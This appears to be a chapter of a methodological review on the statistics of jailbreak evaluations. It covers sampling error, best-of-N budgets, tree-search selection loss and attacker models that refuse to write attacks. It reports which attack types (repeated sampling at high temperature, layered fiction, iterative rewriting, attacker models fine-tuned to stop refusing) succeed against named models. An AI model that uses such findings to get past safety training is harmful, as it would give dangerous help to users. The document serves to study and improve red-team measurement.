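In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks five times each with different random seeds. Success rates usually varied by no more than 20 percentage points between runs, but in one configuration they varied by 50. The test used only ten requests, so a different result on one request changed the success rate by ten points. The configurations kept the same relative order across seeds, which is some evidence that large differences between attacks survive a rerun.

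An ordinary confidence interval covers all four sources if the requests are a random sample and each one gets its own independent attack, answer and verdict. It fails when the requests share something random. For example, if an attacker model writes one prompt template and the tester applies it to all 50 requests, an unlucky template lowers all 50 results, and the tester can detect this only by repeating the whole run.

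### One inversion among 72 comparisons

On Vicuna, the translation attack succeeded on 3 of 50 requests, while direct requests succeeded on 12 (Fisher's test, p = 0.023). Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many requests succeeded both ways, so McNemar's p could range from 0.004, if all three successful translated requests also succeeded directly, to 0.035, if none did. If this were the only comparison, it would be decent evidence of a real inversion.

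But it is one of 72 comparisons between an attack and its baseline, and it stands out because it shows the largest drop. Even if none of the attacks had any effect, we should expect one or two p-values this small among 72 comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0007 for all 72, or 0.0016 for the 32 that could have shown an inversion. Even the most favourable p-value, 0.004, is above both thresholds.

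That correction is too strict here, because in most of the 32 comparisons the attack beat the baseline by so much that chance is very unlikely to have reversed the result. A fair threshold lies between 0.0016 and 0.05, which leaves the translation result suggestive but unproven. Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for any of their differences. The best check would be to repeat only the translation comparison on new requests, which would need no correction because the tester would have chosen that comparison in advance.

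The other two inversions are too small to distinguish from chance. Four successes against one gives p = 0.36 on Fisher's test and between 0.25 and 0.38 on McNemar's. Two successes against none gives p = 0.50 on both tests.

In another benchmark, apparent harm from something that should help turned out to be noise. SkillsBench tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of expert instructions for a task. Skills usually help, but agents seemed to do worse with them on some tasks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 83 tasks and found 26 significant gains and no significant losses. They corrected for multiple comparisons with a method that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results and is less strict than Bonferroni. Before correction, the smallest p-value among the 17 tasks with apparent losses was 0.15.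 Each combination of agent and task had at most three runs per condition, so the test could easily have missed a real loss. But eight of the 13 losing tasks that appeared in both batches of data showed a loss in one batch and a gain in the other.

### How solid are the MLCommons gaps?

The MLCommons gap of −2.64 percentage points for sexual content rests on a baseline of 24 requests sent to eight models, or 192 responses, of which 39 were unsafe. The standard error of that rate is

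√( 0.203 × 0.797 / 192 ) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points, which is already larger than the gap. The Wilson interval runs from 15.2% to 26.6% and easily includes the 17.67% that the benchmark found under attack. In responses, the entire drop is worth about five of the 192.

This calculation treats the 192 responses as independent, but they are eight answers to each of 24 requests. A request that gets an unsafe answer from one model is probably more likely to get one from the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 8 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 192 responses are equivalent to 113 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 3.8 points. Some of this extra error cancels out in the gap between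 the attacks' scores, because the attacks used the same 24 requests, but calculating how much requires the results for each request, which MLCommons withholds.

Maple and colleagues call the 24-request baseline the smallest sample in their pipeline and plan to enlarge it. They also decided not to publish each model's results by hazard until they can give margins of error.

Each negative gap for a whole model rests on 264 baseline requests. At the benchmark's average baseline of 11%, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a single model's gap of −1 or −2 could easily be chance. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, and chance would produce two or three if the attacks had no overall effect on any of them. It would still be puzzling if the attacks achieved little on large models, since they were supposed to work, but that would be less strange than if they had made those models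 safer.

Conley and Chang tested Amazon's Nova models with several hundred conversations each and found drops of 26 points or more, which chance can't explain. Of the six model-level inversions in the MLCommons and Cisco studies, only the three from Amazon are clearly too large to be luck.

### How often does luck reverse a real difference?

Suppose an attack really is better than asking directly, with true success rates of 15% and 10%. A tester tries each on 50 requests. If the outcomes are independent, the number of successes in each test follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that the attack scores lower is the sum, over every possible count d, of

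P(direct = d) × P(attack < d)

The worse attack comes out ahead 18.0% of the time and ties 9.1% of the time, so the better attack comes out ahead only 72.9% of the time.

Most studies test several attacks, which makes it more likely that at least one will score below direct requests by chance. Suppose there are six attacks, each with a true success rate of 15%, and the tester compares them all with the same set of 50 direct requests. The chance that at least one attack scores below the direct requests is 49%, and the chance that all six do is 1.3%. A single inversion among several attacks is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong, but if every attack does worse than asking directly, the tester should look for a cause.

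The spread among the six attacks would also look meaningful. Although all six are equally good, the highest score would be about 22% on average and the lowest about 9%.

A bigger test fixes this, but it has to be much bigger. Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a significance threshold of 0.05. To separate 10% from 15% with independent samples takes about 680 requests for each attack. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired tests:

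N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two attacks' outcomes on the same request. The more often the two attacks succeed on the same requests, the fewer requests the tester needs.

| Correlation between outcomes | Requests needed to separate 10% from 15% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 680 |
| 0.3 | about 480 |
| 0.5 | about 350 |
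| 0.79 (the most these rates allow) | about 150 |

The last row describes an attack that succeeds on every question where the direct request succeeds, and on some others. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired design typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one. Pairing may help less with attacks. An attack that gets past some refusals but spoils requests that would have worked directly will have a low, perhaps even negative, correlation with the baseline, and this is the kind of attack that might produce an inversion.

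Kotawala also warns about a common way of adjusting for pairing, which is to take the per-group sample size that some popular calculators give for an unpaired test and multiply it by 1 − ρ. For small differences, this gives only about half the number required. In Kotawala's example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

### Requests chosen because they failed

Luck can also enter before the comparison starts, through the selection of requests. Suppose that each of 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of success when sent unchanged. A tester sends them all once and keeps the 100 or so that succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 15% will succeed on about 15 of these, so the success rate seems to fall from 100% to 15%. But if the tester sent the same 100 requests again unchanged, only about ten would succeed. The drop is an example of regression to the mean, because the requests were selected for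 successes that were due to luck.

Zhang and Long show that chance can look like a real effect. They tested a rule that used an agent's score without skills to decide whether to load the skills. In the logs, the rule appeared to raise scores by 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, and the rule still appeared to raise scores by 4 to 7 points. This happened because the same runs, lucky or unlucky, were used both to decide what to load and to measure the result. On runs that weren't used to make the decision, the rule gave no significant improvement.

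However, regression to the mean doesn't explain every fall from a high baseline. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of models from the same family and found that, as expected, scores mostly rose on low-scoring questions and fell on high-scoring ones. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, and regression doesn't explain why the subjects differed.

MLCommons kept only requests on which at least two of its 12 screening models (16.7%) had failed. On the eight tested models, the average failure rate fell to 11.08%, and it exceeded 16.7% for only three of the 11 hazards. This looks like regression to the mean, although the tested models may be safer than the screening models.

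A fall between the screening and the baseline doesn't create a negative gap, because MLCommons sent the direct requests again to measure the baseline. Any luck in the screening models' answers didn't carry over to the later results for either the direct requests or the attacks.

A request may succeed partly because of its subject and partly because of its exact wording. If the screening picked out wordings that happened to work, the baseline kept that advantage because it used the same words, and the attacks lost it because they changed them. Any other rewording could then have produced a negative gap too. The second step of the selection favoured requests that most models had answered safely, which pushes in the opposite direction, and the published figures do not show which effect was larger. MLCommons could test whether the selection contributed by sending harmless rewordings of the same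 requests. If those also succeeded less often than the originals, the selection would explain at least part of the gap.

Singling out sexual content after seeing the results carries a smaller risk. It had the highest measured baseline of the 11 hazards, and the highest of several noisy measurements is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, so its gap is probably a little too negative.

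### When harmful answers are rare

The newest models often answer fewer than one in 100 plain harmful requests, and at such low rates the order of two attacks depends largely on chance. Suppose that a direct request succeeds once in 1,000 times and an attack doubles that rate. If each were tested on 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, the attack would succeed more often than the direct request in fewer than half of all tests. It would tie in 34% of them and succeed less often in 18%.

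Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes about 4,670 requests per model. A benchmark the size of AdvBench would have only 23% power to detect that difference, even with a slightly more lenient one-sided test.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent requests, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would still pass that test 59% of the time.

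To measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the harm rate is p and one in which it is half of that. The clean result is less likely under the first hypothesis by the factor

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

A value near 1 means that the result is almost worthless as evidence. For p = 0.1% and 520 requests, Λ is 0.77. The required number of requests grows in proportion to 1/p:

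| Goal of a test with no harmful answers | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model has the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance that a model with rate p passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut those odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent requests, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

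The result is more encouraging for common harms. If the suspected rate is 1%, getting no harmful answers from 520 requests is stronger evidence than getting one, because a 1% rate should have produced several. Below a rate of about 0.13%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than 519 refusals.

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but the trials in adaptive attacks often aren't independent. Kaur counts 100 prompts from one expert, each based on the reply to the last, as one trial. If an attacker model uses what it learned from one request on the next, 50 requests may contain far fewer than 50 independent trials, which would make the usual confidence interval too narrow. To get a second independent trial, the tester has to start again with a new seed or operator and no memory of the first attempt.

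Fewer trials can be enough if the attack distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's invented example, an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 plain requests with no harmful answer, when the suspected rate of harmful answers is 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failures are weaker evidence than that single failure. A tester can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, but Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the result.

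## Did both attacks get the same number of tries?

Testing more requests makes a success rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for unequal attempt budgets, which can produce an inversion by themselves.

### How small chances add up

If a direct request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is the repeated-sampling formula.

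If a direct request has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries and 64% in fifty. An attack that succeeds on 30% of requests in a single try is fifteen times as effective per try, but eighteen tries of the direct request are more likely to produce a success than one try of the attack. If a tester scored the direct request on its best of fifty responses and the attack on its only response, the model would look much safer under attack, resisting 70% of the attacks but only 36% of the direct requests.

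The formula applies only if the target's answers vary randomly between tries. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt adds very little. Extra tries also don't help if p is zero, because the request can never succeed.

A difference in the number of tries can explain an inversion only if the less successful attack had fewer. That wasn't the case in the largest inversions described so far. MLCommons drew one response to each prompt, with and without an attack. In Cisco's tests of the Amazon models, the less successful attacks were conversations, which gave the attacker several turns instead of the one it got with a single prompt.

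More tries usually raise the attack success rate (ASR), but they can lower it if the ASR counts attempts instead of requests. Suppose an adaptive attack gets up to ten tries at each of 100 requests and succeeds on 50 of them, on the fourth try on average. It uses 200 attempts on those 50 requests and 500 on the others, so only about 7% of its attempts succeed. A direct attack that tries each request once and succeeds on 12 would have a higher ASR, at 12%, although the adaptive attack succeeded on about four times as many requests.

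### Why the order can change as the budget grows

An attack that is better on one try can fall behind when both attacks get the same larger number of tries, because some requests are much harder than others and attacks differ in how they spread their successes. For example, a broad attack might have a 5% chance on every request, while a narrow one has a 50% chance on a fifth of the requests and no chance on the rest. The narrow attack averages 10% per try, twice as much as the broad one.

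| Tries per request | Broad attack, requests broken (%) | Narrow attack, requests broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 20.0 |

The curves cross between the fourth and fifth try. After that, the narrow attack has broken nearly everything it can break, while the broad attack keeps finding new successes. Both attacks had the same number of tries in every row, but which one is stronger still depends on how many tries the tester chose.

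A tester also can't put an average success rate into the formula. In this example, p = 10% and K = 20 give a predicted success rate of 88% for the narrow attack, but the true rate is 20%. The tester has to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. Averaging first always overstates the total if requests differ in difficulty, because extra tries on an easy request add little.

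Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a way of predicting results at large budgets. They give each request its own success probability and describe the spread of these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large K, the share of requests broken is then approximately

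ASR after K tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra tries help slowly. For example, an attack with α = 0.4 and β = 4 and another with α = 0.1 and β = 1 both succeed on about 9% of single tries. After 100 tries, the model predicts that the attack with the larger α will have broken 74% of requests and the other only 40%.

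Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points. But a beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted curve always climbs towards 100%, even for an attack whose real success rate levels off at 20%. Predictions for far more tries than were tested may therefore be too high.

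Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of the request had a lower success rate than the rival attack ADV-LLM after one try, but a higher one after 15.

Extra tries can help one attack much more than another, even against the same target and defence. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports results for two attacks on a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 100 tries per request. From the first try to the hundredth, one attack's success rate rose from 4.7% to 67.0%, while that of the other, which only altered individual characters, rose by 3.0 percentage points. A tester who compared them after one try would have found that both hardly worked.

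### Eleven attacks on one scale

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 11 attacks up to 100 responses from the target model for each of 200 harmful requests. The same judge checked every response, and a request counted as broken once one response was judged harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search had broken 60.5% of requests after five responses, compared with 43.5% for random text changes. After 100 responses, the tree search had broken 91.5% and random changes 96.0%. The early gap is far too large to be chance. The later gap is nine requests out of 200, which is borderline, so it is safest to conclude only that random changes caught up.

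Results at the full budget vary a lot between targets. The table compares these two attacks with a static one, a set of eight fixed templates. The static attack had only eight tries because a tester then has no new templates to send.

| Target model | Eight static templates (%) | Random text changes, 100 tries (%) | Tree search, 100 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 96.0 | 91.5 |
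| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.5 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.5 | 71.0 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 54.5 | 85.0 |

The tree search is the only adaptive attack in the table, and it did worse than the static templates on all five models despite having more than twelve times the budget, so a shortage of tries can't be the reason. One possible reason is that its attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small by current standards. The target's refusals may also matter. He and colleagues suggest that the GPT-OSS models hampered another adaptive attack by refusing in almost the same words each time, which gave the attack little to learn from.

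When an attack gets only a few tries, a good template has an advantage because it needs no search. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B with one response each. Random changes and an attack that refines one prompt at a time both still had lower success rates after ten tries. A tester who allowed ten tries would rank the static attack above the adaptive one, and that ranking would be correct for attackers who have only ten tries.

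### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found an especially lopsided comparison in a published study of Llama 2 13B Chat. The study proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies only the target's generation settings, such as temperature. This attack succeeded on 89% of requests, while a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for text to append to the request succeeded on 31%. At face value, this is an inversion, because the simpler attack worked almost three times as often.

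The figure for the plain request is based on 392 tries, and the figure for the gradient-based search is based on one. For the plain request, the study drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the one that looked most harmful. The search ran for 500 steps, but the study used only the text from the last step and drew a single response to it. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 texts the search produced and counted a success on any of them.

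They then checked whether the generation settings mattered. They added two higher temperatures and drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting and rose only at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

The explanation is the same as for the broad and narrow attacks. At a higher temperature, many requests that usually succeeded now succeed less often, but some that never succeeded now have a small chance. These changes roughly cancel out in the average success rate for one try. Over 49 tries, the small chances add up, and the losses on the easy requests hardly matter. Depending on K, a tester could conclude that temperature makes no difference or a large one.

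Plain requests reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, the highest tried. That figure is not strictly comparable with the best published jailbreak's 88%, partly because the two were scored by different judges. The published figure also has a margin of four points either way, and the jailbreaks may have run at a lower temperature. If they did, part of their apparent weakness came from that setting.

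The 83% is also a poor measure of danger, because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. This doesn't affect the comparison with the jailbreaks, which used the same requests, but the 83% doesn't mean that 50 tries will get dangerous help from the model four times out of five.

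### A lead of 32 points that became a deficit of 50

Nguyen and colleagues varied the budgets of two attacks and found that their ranking reversed. One attack wraps the request in layered science fiction, and the other rewrites it over several rounds. Both targeted Vicuna-7B with 50 requests, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

| Set-up | Layered fiction | Rewriting | Lead for rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
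| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | +32 |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) | −50 |

The revised set-up gives both attacks at most five responses per request. It cuts the rewriting attack from 25 responses to five, and from five searches with different starting points to one. Each rewrite builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may never recover, and there is now no second search. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer starting points. One search with 25 rounds, or five searches with one round each, would have helped to tell them apart.

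The repeated-sampling formula can roughly estimate how much the starting points matter. If each separate search succeeds 16% of the time, five independent searches would succeed at least once on up to 58% of requests. That is close to the observed 64%, given that each rate comes from only 50 requests. The lost starting points could therefore account for most of the fall, even if rewriting is a good attack.

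For layered fiction, the formula predicts a higher success rate than the experiment found. A 32% chance on every request would become 85% after five tries, but the observed figure was 66%. The attack is probably fairly narrow, failing on some requests however often the tester sends it. Its lead might shrink again if each attack got 50 tries.

### A hundred plain requests

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times with no attack. They didn't choose the temperature to cause failures; they used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. None of the requests had succeeded in their main test, which sent each one once. With 100 tries, 50% succeeded according to the Qwen3-30B judge and about 42% according to an informal check by hand, but the figures from the other two judges were 80% and 100%.

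All eight attacks in the main test did worse on this model. According to the same judge, the best of them broke 30% of the requests, and the judge chose from at most five responses for any attack. The plain requests had many more tries, so it would be wrong to conclude from their 50% that Llama 2 was safer under every attack than under plain requests.

The experiment also shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per try, about half would succeed within 100 tries each. In a test with one try per request, the same model would refuse all 50 requests about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They do not establish how much of the increase comes from incoherent answers that a judge mistook for harmful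 ones.

### What should count as a try?

Giving two attacks equal budgets requires choosing what to count, because attacks use different resources. A template attack runs only the target model. An adaptive attack also runs an attacker model and often a judge, and a gradient-based attack needs many calculations inside the target. Two attacks that get the same number of responses from the target may therefore use very different amounts of computing.

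He and colleagues argue for counting responses from the target anyway. Every black-box attack has to use them, and a tester can count them even when a company reveals nothing about its model. Responses are also what real attackers are most likely to run out of, since companies limit requests and suspend suspicious accounts. OpenAI even suspended the account used for *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) during preliminary experiments, although the team had a research grant for red-teaming.

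However, counting only the target's responses understates the effort behind attacks that do work before contacting the target. The most successful attack in the comparison by He and colleagues succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average and needed only 3.9 responses from the target for each one, partly because an attacker model repeatedly rewrote the prompt before sending anything. The comparison therefore reports calls to the attacker model separately. Of the attacks that used an attacker model, none was the most efficient in both target responses and attacker calls.

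Some benchmarks deliberately leave budgets unequal. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, because a common limit might keep the attack from working as intended. This is sensible for checking whether published results hold up, but it is a poor basis for ranking attacks. The benchmark also plots each attack's success rate against the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) it used.

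A tester who has stored too many responses can work out the result for a smaller budget without running anything again. If h of the m stored responses to a request are harmful, the chance that a random selection of K includes at least one harmful response is

1 − C(m − h, K) / C(m, K)

where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from m. With two harmful responses out of 100, for example, the chance for ten tries is 19%. The tester can then compare 100 plain requests fairly with an attack that had only ten tries. This works only when the responses are interchangeable. In an adaptive attack, the tenth prompt depends on the nine before it, so the tester has to take the first ten in the order they came.

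### When equal budgets don't remove the inversion

If unequal budgets caused an inversion, giving both attacks the same budget should remove it. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* includes such a test, although its purpose was to introduce a new attack. The researchers ran an existing adaptive attack at its usual low budget and again with 512 responses per request. They compared it with random text changes, which also got 512 responses per request.

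On Qwen2.5-32B, the adaptive attack at its usual budget succeeded on about 43 of 100 requests, compared with 50 for random changes. With equal budgets, the adaptive attack succeeded on 67, a clear lead. It had looked weaker because the budgets were unequal.

The result was different for Llama 3 8B. On the 60 requests used to develop the new attack, the larger budget raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 19% to 33%, but random changes reached 73%. More tries also helped the adaptive attack on the other 40 requests, though it remained far behind. Something other than the budget must therefore explain most of the gap.

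An adaptive attack can beat repetition only if it learns something useful from each reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker model that had up to ten turns to learn from its failures. The attacker did no better than it would have by repeating its first turn independently the same number of times.

### Finding a successful prompt and returning another

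A search may also find a prompt that works but return a different one. This selection loss can make a thorough search look weak, because the tester scores only what the search returns. In the invented test at the start, the judge read only the last answer, which is equivalent to always selecting the latest prompt.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They ran a tree search 120 times against each of four small open models, with up to 12 responses per run. The search uses a score to decide which prompts to keep. In one version, a judge rated the target's answers. In another, the target's own word probabilities were used to estimate how likely it was to begin a harmful answer within its first eight tokens.

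The any-leaf success rate is the share of runs in which at least one of the final prompts worked, and the deploy success rate is the share in which the prompt the search returned worked. The two rates were the same when the judge both guided the search and chose the prompt, but far apart when the probability score did both.

| Target model | Judge-guided search, any-leaf and deploy (%) | Probability-guided search, any-leaf (%) | Probability-guided search, deploy (%) |
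|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 | 58.3 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 64.2 | 73.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.8 | 62.5 | 36.7 |

On three of the four models, the probability-guided search found a working prompt more often than the judge-guided one, yet it returned a working prompt only about half as often. On DeepSeek-R1, it found a working prompt in 73.3% of runs but failed to return one in more than half of those runs. A tester who saw only the deploy rates would think the probability score had made the search much worse.

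The loss disappeared when Kapoor and colleagues used the judge to choose from the prompts that the probability-guided search had found. This was bound to happen, because the same judge determined what counted as a success. The result confirms that the loss came from the choice of prompt and not from the search, but it does not show that a different judge would choose equally well. The same pattern appeared with an attack that refines one prompt at a time, where choosing by the probability score lost 35% to 42% of the successes.

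The loss is smaller when the selection rule agrees more closely with the final judge. In the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, a scoring model chose the response it rated most harmful, and a separate judge then labelled it. The developers had trained both models in the same way, and the success rate was only slightly lower than when the judge also chose the response.

The rate a tester should report depends on the attacker. Attackers who can recognise a useful answer will stop when they get one, so the any-leaf rate better estimates what they could achieve. Attackers who can't tell a correct technical answer from a plausible wrong one may pick the wrong response, so the deploy rate may be more accurate for them.

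## Did the attacker model hold back?

An attack can also fail because the attacker model didn't really attempt it. The safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests often makes them refuse to write jailbreaks too. If the attacker model refuses, the target is never attacked, but the request still counts towards its safety score as one it resisted.

In an **attacker refusal**, the attacker model declines to write the attack and usually says so. In **silent softening**, it returns a correctly formatted prompt that isn't a serious attack, or that asks for something much milder than the original request. In **goal drift**, it gradually loses the original harmful request as it rewrites the prompt over several rounds. Safety training can cause all three, though drift may also occur because the model isn't capable enough to keep track of the request. Softening and drift are hard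 to spot in the results because the target gives harmless answers to harmless prompts, and the judge correctly labels them harmless.

### What refusals do to the score

Suppose that the attacker model refuses to work on a share r of the requests. When it delivers an attack, the attack succeeds with probability a. When it refuses, whatever the test does instead succeeds with probability b. Then

measured success = (1 − r)a + rb

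The value of b depends on what the testing software does when the attacker refuses. If it skips the target, b is zero. If it sends the refusal to the target as the prompt, b is also about zero, because an apology gives the target nothing harmful to answer. If it sends the direct request instead, b is the success rate of direct requests.

Take an attack that succeeds 30% of the time when delivered, on a target that gives harmful answers to 10% of direct requests. With no refusals, the attack is three times as successful as asking directly. With b = 0, its measured success falls below 10% once the attacker model refuses more than 67% of the requests. In general, if d is the success rate of direct requests, the order inverts when

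r > (a − d) / (a − b)

The stronger an attack is, the more often the attacker model can refuse to carry it out before it scores below the direct requests. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time when the attacker model doesn't refuse falls below them only when the refusal rate r passes 83%, while one that succeeds 15% of the time falls below them once r passes 33%.

At r = 85%, the published score depends mostly on how the tester accounts for the refusals.

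| How the tester counts attacker refusals | Calculation | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As safe responses by the target | 0.15 × 30 | 4.5 |
| Replaced by the direct request | 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 10 | 13 |
| Excluded | 30 | 30 |

Only the first rule produces an inversion. It measures how well this attacker model performs, including its refusals, which is useful to someone deciding whether to use it but gives little information about the target. Replacing refusals with the direct request represents an attacker who makes the request directly when the attacker model refuses. By the containment argument, this rule cannot produce an inversion as long as delivered attacks do at least as well as direct requests.

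Excluding the refusals comes closest to measuring the attack itself, but it keeps only the requests the attacker model accepted, which are probably the milder ones. Suppose that half of 100 requests are mild and half are severe, and that the attack would succeed on 40% of the mild ones and 20% of the severe ones, or 30% overall. If the attacker model refuses all the severe requests and 35 of the mild ones, it refuses 85 in total, and the 15 attacks it delivers succeed 40% of the time. A fair comparison would use the results of sending the same 15 requests directly to the target model. Even then, six successes out of 15 give a 95% interval of 20% to 64%, so the comparison would be very imprecise.

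In an attack with several rounds, each refusal by the attacker model also uses up a round. If each delivered prompt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten rounds succeeds 65% of the time. If the attacker model independently refuses in 85% of rounds, the chance of success drops to 1.5% per round and 14% over ten rounds. Two attacks with the same number of allowed rounds can therefore differ greatly in how many prompts reach the target.

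### How often attacker models refuse

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. If those refusals counted as safe responses, only 15% of attempts would deliver an attack, and those attacks would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to beat direct requests that succeed 10% of the time.

Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned another model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10,000 adversarial examples so it would stop refusing. He used it to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with five harmful goals, holding one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal and target. The three targets also served as judges, scoring every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, two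 against Claude and one against each of the other targets.

Even the fine-tuned attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini about malicious code. The software logged each refusal, sent nothing to the target and went on to the next round. Owiredu-Ashley points out that this makes Gemini look more resistant than it may be. He suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, but he did not test this. If he is right, r depends on the target, and a target whose wording makes the attacker refuse is scored as resisting attacks that it never received.

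The effect on ADVERSA's results was probably small. Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, and the attacker's refusals took up about 7% of them. No attack on any target succeeded after the second round, partly because the targets refused more consistently as the conversations went on. Claude failed in two conversations and Gemini in one, and a difference of one conversation out of 15 is far too small to rank the models, with or without the attacker's refusals.

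Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on more requests in *ATTCK-R*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to attack three small models with 100 harmful goals each, and it produced usable attacks for only 16, 21 and 17 goals. Even if all those attacks had worked, its success rate could not have exceeded 21% on any of the three. Their smallest Qwen3 attacker, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, succeeded on an average of 65% of goals across all the targets. Rahman and colleagues found that only Qwen3 models complied consistently, and that most of the others refused even when told the purpose was red-teaming. They did not fully compare how each attacker's willingness affected its success.

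Attackers' refusal rates also differ widely between model families in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first released June 2025). The researchers trained each model to play both sides of a red-team game. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to trick the defender, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten request. Another model then checked thousands of the attacker's outputs for refusals.

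| Model playing both roles | Refusals by the attacker | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals stripped out before training | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11 |

A refusal rate of 25% would cut a true success rate of 30% to about 22%. That is enough to distort a comparison between targets, but the attack would still score above a direct rate of 10%. The average also hides large differences between versions of the same model. One version of Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite even a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge, while another at the same stage of training completed every rewrite in the examples that Liu and colleagues show.

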